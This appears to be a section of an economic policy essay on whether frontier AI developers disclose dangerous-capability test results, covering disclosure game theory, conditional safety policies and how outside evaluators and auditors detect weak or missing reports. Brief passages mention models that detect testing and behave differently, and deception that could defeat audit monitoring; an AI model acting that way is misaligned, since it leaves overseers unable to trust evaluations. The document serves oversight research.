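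Almost a third of the silent developers in this example are above the government's line, but the weak models bring the average down far enough that the government leaves them all alone. If it intervened against every silent developer instead, silence would give no protection and all of them would publish. But that policy would be harsh on any developers who were silent because they had no results.

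Anthropic publicised the hacking ability of Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the government's order against Fable 5. The next rival to find a similar ability may expect to lose more from the government's reaction, and might prefer to show the model to selected customers and say little in public. Finding a dangerous ability in biology creates less of a conflict, because it is bad news for nearly every audience.

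Other developers are also an audience. Smith distinguishes news that shows a firm's own strength, which may discourage competitors, from news about a shared opportunity, which encourages them. A report that a new training method produced an unexpected ability could do either. If rivals are already pursuing that ability, the developer loses little by telling them about it. The economist Hotz gives another reason for silence in markets where products differ in several ways and customers want different things. Better information can make customers more willing to switch, which lowers prices, so even a firm with a good product may prefer not to publish.

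### A duty to disclose without a duty to test

Developers decide whether to test, and a disclosure rule can change that decision. That choice is missing from the analysis so far, in which chance determines whether a developer has results.

When outsiders are unsure whether a developer has results, a developer that tests can publish a result above the cutoff t and hide one below it, whereas a developer that doesn't test always gets t. Testing is therefore worth (1 − t)²/2 on average. This is 0.125 if outsiders expect nobody to test, about 0.29 if they put p at 0.9, and 0.5 if they expect everyone to test. Testing becomes more valuable as it becomes more common, because silence looks worse.

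If a test costs 0.2, there are two stable outcomes, one where no developer tests and one where every developer does. If no one else tests, a developer would gain only 0.125 by testing, which is less than the cost. If everyone else tests, a developer that didn't would lose 0.5, which is more than the 0.2 it would save.

Suppose a law requires every developer that has tested to publish the result, and officials enforce it perfectly. Outsiders then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they put its model at the average, 0.5. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, which also averages 0.5, and it has paid for the test, so no developer tests. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite identified this effect in a 1985 paper, which first appeared as a 1984 working paper, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. Without the law, a developer has to test to avoid suspicion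 because it cannot prove that it hasn't tested, and the law removes this pressure by making its ignorance believable.

Economists disagree about whether the lost testing matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information, and that compulsory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers. The incentive is too strong because part of what a seller gains from a test is the chance to hide a bad result at the buyer's expense. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, are more favourable to voluntary disclosure. Consumers are better off if firms must disclose what they know, but firms learn more about risks if disclosure is voluntary, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

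For dangerous capabilities, too little testing is surely a bigger worry than too much. A cyberattack or an epidemic would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the developer, so a test can be worth far more to society than to the company paying for it.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that Shavell's case for compulsory disclosure also weakens when owners know more than buyers even before the owners investigate. AI developers usually do, because they have watched the model during training and used it themselves. A developer that suspects a bad result has the strongest reason not to test, so outsiders should not assume that an untested model is an average one.

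Stricter enforcement does not remove the problem. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model a firm that risks detection and a fine if it withholds its findings. More monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from investigating, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the underlying point that a seller can escape liability either by disclosing what it learns or by not learning it.

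The disclosure norm has to begin with a duty to test models with serious elicitation, because a developer that tested weakly could publish everything it found and still know little about what its model can do.

### How silence depends on other developers

Complete unravelling would not meet Calvert's dependence requirement, because if outsiders were certain that every developer had results, each developer would want to publish regardless of what its rivals did.

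Silence reveals less when outsiders doubt that results exist. If few developers test, a silent one may well have nothing to report. As testing and publishing become nearly universal, outsiders will find that harder to believe, so p rises for any developer that stays silent. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds a related effect when investors may learn whether a firm has received information. The firm withholds information that falls below a cutoff, and the cutoff is lower when investors are more likely to know the firm has it.

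Suppose outsiders put p at 0.5 when half of the other developers test and publish, and at 0.9 when nearly all do. A developer whose results show a safety of 0.3 gets 0.41 from silence in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Its compliance advantage therefore rises from −0.11 to 0.06, and it switches from withholding to publishing because more of its rivals test and publish. Calvert's definition requires this kind of dependence on what others do. No developer has to punish another deliberately, but outsiders must notice which developers are silent.

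Disclosure by others can also weaken a developer's reason to publish. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) summarises a model by Navin Kartik and colleagues in which several people hold separate evidence and each may show it to the same audience. If disclosure is free, what one person chooses to disclose does not depend on the others. If disclosure is costly, each person discloses less when the others disclose more, and if concealment is costly, each discloses more. Developers' reports on a shared question, such as how well a common safeguard works, could follow this pattern. Companies worried about trade secrets would leave the reporting to others, while companies worried about liability for concealment would disclose more when others did.

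What outsiders infer from silence puts the least pressure to publish on the developers with the worst results. In the example above, a developer with a safety of 0.1 still prefers silence when p is 0.9, and only narrowly prefers to publish when p is 0.99. Calvert's definition allows for a few holdouts, but here they would tend to be the developers whose models most needed attention.

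## How the best response depends on how many others disclose

A developer's silence looks worse when most of its rivals publish, and disclosing costs it more when none of them do. A simple formula can combine these effects with the payoffs that don't depend on rivals. Let N be the number of developers, k the number of others that disclose, and x = k/(N − 1) the share of the others that disclose. The compliance advantage is then

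A(k) = b − c + s·x − r·(1 − x).

- b is the private gain from disclosing, such as influence over future rules.
- c is the private cost, such as delay or a higher risk of government intervention.
- s is the harm from staying silent when all the others disclose, mostly because outsiders suspect a silent developer of hiding something.
- r is the competitive loss from disclosing when none of the others do.

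If half of the others disclose, half of s and half of r apply. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values below are illustrative.

### A norm that survives one holdout

With nine developers and b = 2, c = 6, s = 5 and r = 3, disclosing gives each developer a net loss of 4 before counting the effect of rivals' choices. If all eight others disclose, a developer that stays silent loses 5, so A(8) = 5 − 4 = 1. A falls by (s + r)/(N − 1), which is 1 here, for each other developer that doesn't disclose. A(7) is therefore 0, A(6) is −1, and A(0) is −7.

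Universal disclosure is an equilibrium with these payoffs. If one developer stops disclosing, each of the remaining eight sees seven others disclosing and is indifferent between disclosing and stopping, so disclosing is still a best response. If two stop, each of the remaining seven sees only six others disclosing and would gain 1 by stopping too. Each developer that stops increases the gain from stopping for the rest, so they continue to stop until nobody discloses.

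The norm therefore barely meets Calvert's adherence requirement if "nearly all" allows for one holdout. If the private cost rose from 6 to 6.1, a single holdout would end the norm.

Setting A(k) to zero gives the tipping point, the number of other disclosers at which a developer is indifferent:

k* = (N − 1)(c − b + r)/(s + r).

In the example, k* is 7. Universal silence is also an equilibrium, and a much sturdier one, because six developers could start publishing without giving any of the other three a reason to join them.

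With s = 3, the values are A(8) = −1, A(7) = −1.75 and A(6) = −2.5. Each developer would gain by not disclosing even if all the others disclosed, so the norm fails unless something else, such as a penalty, makes up the shortfall. If the other payoffs stay fixed, s must be at least 4 for universal disclosure to be an equilibrium. For disclosure to remain a best response when one other developer withholds, s must be at least 5, rising to about 6.3 when two withhold and 8.2 when three do.

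These figures assume that the harm from silence grows in proportion to the number of others who disclose, which may make the norm look more stable than it is. Outsiders might barely notice silence until almost everyone else publishes, and then become very suspicious. If the harm is s·x² instead of s·x, A(8) is still 1 but A(7) falls to about −0.55, so one holdout is enough to make the norm collapse.

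### Three kinds of game

The two ends of the range, A(N − 1) = b − c + s and A(0) = b − c − r, show whether a developer's choice depends on what its rivals do.

| Payoffs | Best response | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|
| s is less than c − b | Withhold, whatever others do | Prisoner's dilemma, if all would prefer universal disclosure to universal silence |
| s is more than c − b, and b is less than c + r | Disclose only if enough others do | Coordination game |
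| b is more than c + r | Disclose, whatever others do | No dependence on others |

With c = 6 and r = 3, a developer would disclose whatever others did only if its private gain were above 9.

The prisoner's dilemma needs its extra condition because A(k) compares two choices open to one developer and does not measure whether the group is better off. Suppose again that each report is worth v to every other developer. If universal silence gives each developer 0, universal disclosure gives each 8v + b − c, or 8v − 4 in the example. With s = 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if v is above 0.5. Below that, developers prefer silence both individually and as a group, and only outsiders lose from it. With s = 5 and v below 0.5, developers could all disclose because the others do, even though each would prefer that nobody did.

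Writers on AI races disagree about which game fits them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' debate about slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, also classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, but treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which is a coordination game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a race between states to build superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", because the race is so dangerous to both sides that each would rather cooperate if the other does.

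That argument is harder to make for disclosure. A developer that races is exposed to the danger it creates, but hiding a test result may add little to a developer's own risk. If disclosure is a coordination game, it is probably mainly because customers and officials distrust a company that stays silent once all the others have disclosed.

### Developers that differ

The formula so far counts every rival equally. It could instead give each developer a weight, based perhaps on its customers or the strength of its models, with x as the share of the other developers' total weight that belongs to those that disclose. Suppose one leading developer has a weight of 5 and each of the other eight has a weight of 1. For a small developer, the others' weights then add up to 12.

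When one developer in nine stops disclosing, the effect depends on which one it is. If it is another small company, x is 11/12 and A is 0.33, so the rest keep disclosing. If it is the leader, x is 7/12 and A is −2.33, and disclosure collapses.

Developers also differ in their own gains and costs, so each has its own tipping point. With equal weights again, and with s = 5 and r = 3, a developer discloses once c − b + 3 others have. If the net cost, c − b, is −3 for the most willing developer and rises by 1 with each successive developer, up to 5, the tipping points run from 0 to 8. The most willing developer discloses alone, the next joins because one other has, and so on until all nine disclose. If all nine had the average net cost of 1, each would wait for four others, so none would disclose.

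If the second developer needed two others to disclose first instead of one, the chain would stop after the first developer. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used chains like this in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and an almost identical one does not.

Whether disclosure survives one developer's exit depends on which developer stops. If the most reluctant one stops, the other eight each still see seven others disclosing, which is enough for all of them. But if the most willing one stops, perhaps after a change of management, the most reluctant no longer sees eight others disclosing and stops too. The next most reluctant then sees too few others and also stops, and this continues until no developer discloses. On Calvert's definition, a developer that would publish regardless of what the others do is not following an institution, but the others' compliance may depend on its disclosure.

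### An experiment with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people respond to rivals, though the experiment was about safe development, not disclosure. It paired participants online to act as competing technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced the company one step, or Unsafe, which advanced it 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

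The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two players split if they tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

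In a simplified version, each player picks one action for the whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average. Write p for the maximum risk. Two safe players split the prize and earn 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 × (1 − p). Safe is therefore a best response to Safe when

59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515 approximately.

Against an unsafe rival, a safe player loses the race and earns 5.4, while an unsafe player expects to earn 68 × (1 − p). Playing unsafe is therefore a best response to an unsafe rival until the risk, p, reaches about 0.921. Mutual safety is an equilibrium when p is above about 0.515 and the only equilibrium when p is above about 0.921.

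As the risk rises, the simplified game takes each of the structures described above. When the risk is below about 0.13, both players do better if both are unsafe. Between about 0.13 and 0.515 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and between 0.515 and 0.921 a coordination game. Above 0.921, Safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

The result changes once players can react to each other. A player who chooses Unsafe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move gains a lead of half a step over someone who is always safe, and wins the race at very little risk. With such strategies available, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium was for both players to start safe and then copy each other, while at 10 and 60 per cent players were unsafe throughout.

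The researchers also simulated a population whose members tended to imitate whichever strategy earned more. When imitation was strong, the strategy that took over depended on the level of risk. At low risk, it was always playing unsafe; at intermediate risk, starting unsafe and then copying; and at high risk, starting safe and then copying. Unsafe choices practically disappeared at high risk.

Among the 338 human participants in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe choices after the first round was 64 per cent at the lowest risk level and 56 per cent at the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would make fewer unsafe choices at 90 per cent risk than at 60, but they did not. A player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

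The rival's last move did predict whether a player chose Unsafe, with the odds more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and then only for rounds after both players had been safe. All these patterns come from exploratory analyses, and the paper warns against treating them as causal estimates.

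The experiment modestly supports the idea that a competitor's conduct affects choices about safety. Real developers have more at stake than a bonus of a few pounds, and more than one rival. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, though its players are language models, which followed more extreme policies than people. More importantly for disclosure, the participants saw every move their rival made, whereas developers cannot see how thoroughly a rival has tested.

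### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers now make parts of their safety policies depend on what their competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, abandoned that approach. According to the new version, if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations alone.

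An appendix contains three commitments related to competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. For now, Anthropic defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence indicates that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
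- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about their own, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a clause of this kind. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after saying so publicly.

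One can read such clauses as conditional cooperation. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying, and rivals can infer from it that their caution would be rewarded. The promise to copy a better safeguard fits Calvert's dependence requirement even more closely, since Anthropic would change its practice because a rival had changed. A conditional promise may also be more believable than a promise to stop alone whatever the consequences. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change that someone at Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, notes that earlier versions of the policy already included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

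The less flattering reading is that competition has become an excuse for weakening commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the insider's defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quoted an earlier account of the commitments that promised delay "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if this promise had an unstated exception for cases where other groups were not delaying.

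The wording of the second commitment partly supports this criticism. Anthropic needs strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, judges that evidence itself, and concedes that it will often lack the information to judge. Its tipping point is therefore N − 1, the highest possible. If every developer adopted the same rule, one careless company would release all the others from their commitments, and none of them would have to move first.

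Anthropic has done things that a company looking only for an excuse would not have needed to do, which counts against the harshest version of the criticism but does not settle the matter. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, which adds that the company would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. In September, its chief executive committed it to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, without waiting for anyone else (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

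The duty to disclose, meanwhile, does not depend on competitors. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it cites competition as a reason to go ahead with a risky model, it must also describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Under its stated policy, then, Anthropic is among the developers that would disclose whatever others do. But it can revise that promise, as it did the promise to pause.

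### Getting from silence to disclosure

Making silence more harmful lowers the tipping point but cannot remove the silent equilibrium. A(0) is b − c − r, which doesn't contain s, because nobody looks suspicious for staying silent when everyone is. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, when the risk of disaster rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety threshold, mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. A group that starts in the silent equilibrium therefore needs a way to move together, or someone to go first.

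In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for going first, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down. He writes that once a few candidates had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. In the formula, this raises s for the companies that lag behind.

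Amodei has an interest in the story, but some outside evidence supports it. As GovAI notes, Anthropic was the first to publish a frontier safety framework, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The joint promise at the Seoul summit also influenced them, however.

In the example with nine equal developers, one company's disclosure raises A for the others only from −7 to −6. If the first to disclose is a leader with five times the weight of each other company, A rises to −3.67, still well below zero. With equal weights, a single example would be enough only if s were at least 53. A leader would do better to change the other payoffs, perhaps by publishing a format that makes reports easier to write, or to find companies with low tipping points and start a chain of disclosures.

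A company should find it easier to keep disclosing alone than to keep slowing down alone, since it can publish its test results without falling behind its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing laboratories, finds that restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. Amodei also sees a tension in leading by example, because it works best for the company in front, but staying in front speeds up the whole field.

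The alternative is a pledge that binds nobody until enough developers have signed. In the earlier example of nine equal developers with s = 5, suppose each report is worth 1 to every other developer and the pledge takes effect when eight have signed.

- If fewer than seven others sign, the pledge fails either way, so signing costs nothing.
- If exactly seven others sign, the last signature brings the pledge into force. The signatory gets about 2.6, compared with 0 if everyone stays silent.
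- If all eight others sign, joining them gives 4 and staying out gives 3.

Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and nobody has to disclose alone. But the threshold has to be high enough. If seven signatures were sufficient, each signatory might see only six others disclosing and would then gain 1 by breaking its word. A threshold of nine would reduce that risk, but it would let any single company block the pledge.

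The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, but those countries had to account for at least two-thirds of consumption. A disclosure pledge could similarly require signatures from named leading developers, or from developers with a minimum combined share of the market, so that it would not take effect while a company large enough to undermine it stayed out. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which requires ratification by all 44 states on a list, still has not taken effect.

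AI companies have come closest to a pledge of this kind in the debate about slowing development. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). It said a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country, but did not say how many would be enough. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

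Companies can also make a joint promise without any threshold. In September six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Signing together can change what each company expects of the others, which is what a coordination game requires, but each company that signs risks too few of the others keeping to the accord.

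Whoever drafts a threshold must also decide which developers count toward it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a slowdown within the United States would not make the risk very small, because making AI safe would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter. A foreign developer's refusal to join would probably weaken a disclosure pledge less than a slowdown, because an American bank choosing between two American suppliers can still distrust the one that doesn't disclose, even if a Chinese company doesn't either.

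A pledge with a threshold can move developers to an equilibrium that already exists, but it cannot create one. With s = 3, all nine developers would still have reason to sign a pledge that took effect only if all nine signed, because each would prefer universal disclosure (worth 4) to universal silence. But once the pledge took effect, each would gain 1 by breaking it.

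## How missing, late or misleading reports could be detected

Developers can break a promise to disclose in several ways, some much easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a system card, but if a company uses a dangerous model only internally, outsiders may not know there is anything to report.

### From a missing report to a hidden model

| Breach | Who could notice | What they would need |
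|---|---|---|
| No report | Anyone | Knowledge that the model exists |
| Late report | Anyone, if the deadline is a public event | The dates of the event and the report |
| Omitted tests | Researchers who compare reports | A list of tests the developer should have run |
| Weak elicitation | Outside testers, users, auditors | Access to the model, skill and computing power |
| No testing | Staff, auditors | The company's internal records |
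| Model used only internally | Staff, auditors | Records of how the company uses its computers |

Several groups already look for missing reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, includes a survey about outside testing before release, internal deployment and whistleblowing. A late report is as easy to notice as a missing one if it is due on the day of release, but if it is due when the company's own staff start using the model, outsiders don't know the due date.

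One way to notice an omitted test is to compare the report with the developer's own safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve such policies against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each one commits its company to. If a company promises a test for cyberattacks in its policy and its report contains none, the omission is obvious. Omissions are harder to detect when the company has promised little.

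With a reporting standard such as STREAM, readers can check a report for missing information without relying on the company's promises. The three reports that Reed and colleagues checked against it were among the most detailed available, so the gaps they found are probably smaller than the industry average. Readers can't use such a checklist to confirm that the statements in a report are true, or that the company didn't run a test five times and report the best result.

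Weak elicitation leaves no gap in the report, so someone has to retest the model more thoroughly to detect it. A developer that didn't test for an ability is harder to catch than one that tested badly, because outsiders who show that the model has the ability still can't tell whether the developer never looked for it or found it and didn't report it.

Missing, late or misleading reports are hardest to detect when a company keeps the model to itself. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) relays a report by Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models much stronger than their public ones. Holding such a model does not breach the norm, but failing to test it or report on it would. The leak established that the models exist, but not whether the companies had tested them or reported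 on them.

### Detection and false alarms

The detection probability, q, is the chance that others find out about a breach. The false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that they wrongly judge a compliant developer to be in breach. Both vary by type of breach. For a missing system card, q is close to 1 and f is close to 0. For weak elicitation, q is much lower, and f is higher because honest testers also miss capabilities.

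A developer that complies still faces a penalty with probability f, so breaking the norm raises that probability only by q − f. If monitors accused every developer after every release, q and f would both be 1, and no developer would have a reason to comply.

The share of alarms that point to a real breach also depends on how common breaches are. Suppose that half of the developers that test weakly trigger an alarm (q = 0.5), as do 5 per cent of the others (f = 0.05). If one developer in ten tests weakly, about 53 per cent of alarms point to a real breach. If only one in fifty does, about 17 per cent do, so when a norm works well and breaches are this rare, most of the developers flagged are innocent.

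### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows why that may not be a good reason to excuse developers. It models a cartel whose members agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that a rival has secretly sold more or that demand was weak.

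In their model, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When the price falls below that level, they all produce more for a set number of periods and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so the firms know that every such price war follows a spell of weak demand. They have to fight it anyway, because otherwise each firm could secretly sell more and blame the low price on demand.

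AI developers could face the same problem. Suppose a company tests a model honestly and reports that it cannot carry out a network attack. Four months later, users get it to carry one out. This can easily happen, because a model's performance depends partly on what OpenAI calls the "harness", the set-up that lets the model use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. Outsiders may build a better harness or use more computing power than the testers did. To rivals, the honest mistake looks much like the result of a deliberately weak test. If rivals excuse every such mistake, companies can test weakly without being punished, but if they don't, they will sometimes punish a company that did its best.

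The original two-developer table shows what this costs. Both developers get 3 when both disclose and 1 when both withhold, and a developer that breaches alone gets 4. Suppose that only A's reports are in doubt, and that weak testing counts as withholding. After an alarm, both developers withhold for T periods and then start disclosing again. Let W be how much more A expects from this arrangement than from permanent silence. Then

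W = 2 + δ(1 − f)W + δf·δ^T·W.

The 2 is what A gains from one period of disclosure. The other terms are the value of continuing, either at once or, after a false alarm, T periods later. By testing weakly A would gain 1 now but raise the chance of an alarm from f to q. Honest testing is therefore a best response if

δ(q − f)(1 − δ^T)W ≥ 1,

which, after substituting for W, becomes

δ(1 − δ^T)(2q − 3f) ≥ 1 − δ.

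The results below use δ = 0.9. The last column is A's average payoff per period, with later periods weighted less. It would be 3 without false alarms.

| q | f | Shortest silence that works | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 period | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 periods | 2.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 periods | 2.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | None | – |

In the last row, even permanent silence would not keep A honest, because a breach only doubles the chance of an alarm and false alarms are so frequent that cooperation isn't worth much.

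A missed capability belongs to a particular model, so rival developers know which company to suspect and could penalize only that company. The cartel's members lack this advantage because a low price doesn't reveal which firm cheated.

They could also wait for repeated alarms. With f at 0.05, an honest developer has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten releases, but only a 9 per cent chance of two or more. A developer that tests weakly every time, with q at 0.5, has a 99 per cent chance of two or more. Somebody would have to keep the record, as Calvert's director does. But a single breach becomes fairly safe, because one weak test in ten releases raises the chance of two or more alarms only from 9 to 22 per cent.

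When an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, a better way to clear an honest developer is to check how hard it tried to elicit that capability. If the developer kept logs of its elicitation, an independent person could read them after the miss came to light. This would reduce the chance of wrongly blaming an honest developer without reducing the chance of detecting a misleading report, but it requires more access than most outsiders have.

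### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers can examine the model itself without relying on the developer's report. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can help confirm that a developer's internal methods measure the ability in question. If they find a dangerous ability that the developer reported as absent, the report was wrong, though they may not know why. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the report was right, especially after a short test.

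Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

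Outsiders find a good deal, but it is unclear how much companies or policymakers do in response. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, with 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a larger set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

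Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, and the study could not count those fixes. An unannounced fix makes the model safer but does less to support a disclosure norm, because rivals and customers still can't tell whether the company acted on a warning or ignored it.

Testers also need to be willing to report bad news. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's more detailed independence standard has serious gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also can't deal with the hope of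 future access, since an evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back. This pressure lowers q even if nobody mentions it.

### Audits with access to confidential records

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for closer inspection. It proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims, and it describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors must take on trust.

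| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Careless testing; selective reporting of favourable results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
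| 3 | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors need at least the second level to detect weak elicitation and missing tests. At that level, they rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, read some of its training and testing logs, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. To find a model the company has told nobody about, they need the third level and a method called compute accounting, in which they track what the company's computers were doing. A large amount of unexplained work may indicate an undeclared model.

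In January 2026 the authors thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by the middle of the year and thought the third and fourth might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Auditors are therefore least prepared to catch the breach of the norm that is hardest to see.

A company could still steer auditors towards its best-behaved model. The auditors might then judge that model correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". They therefore recommend auditing the whole organisation. They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The unravelling argument also treats silence as suspicious, but that inference works better here because an auditor can ask for a particular log that the company must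 have kept, whereas readers of a system card can't be sure that a missing result exists.

Financial auditors failed to prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Frontier AI has only about ten potential clients, so auditors could be even more dependent on them than in accounting. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at the third level, someone other than the audited company pay for the audit.

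For the largest companies, confidentiality matters more than cost. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outside evaluators as a substitute for publishing everything. In October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. How much editorial control METR really has depends on how Anthropic uses that power. METR could at least mark each cut so that readers know a finding is missing.

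OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access in September. The company signed agreements with four assessors in November, but the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. One assessor, Transluce, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The review comes close to what a disclosure norm needs because it examines the company's tests as well as its models, but it does not cover tests for weapons or hacking.

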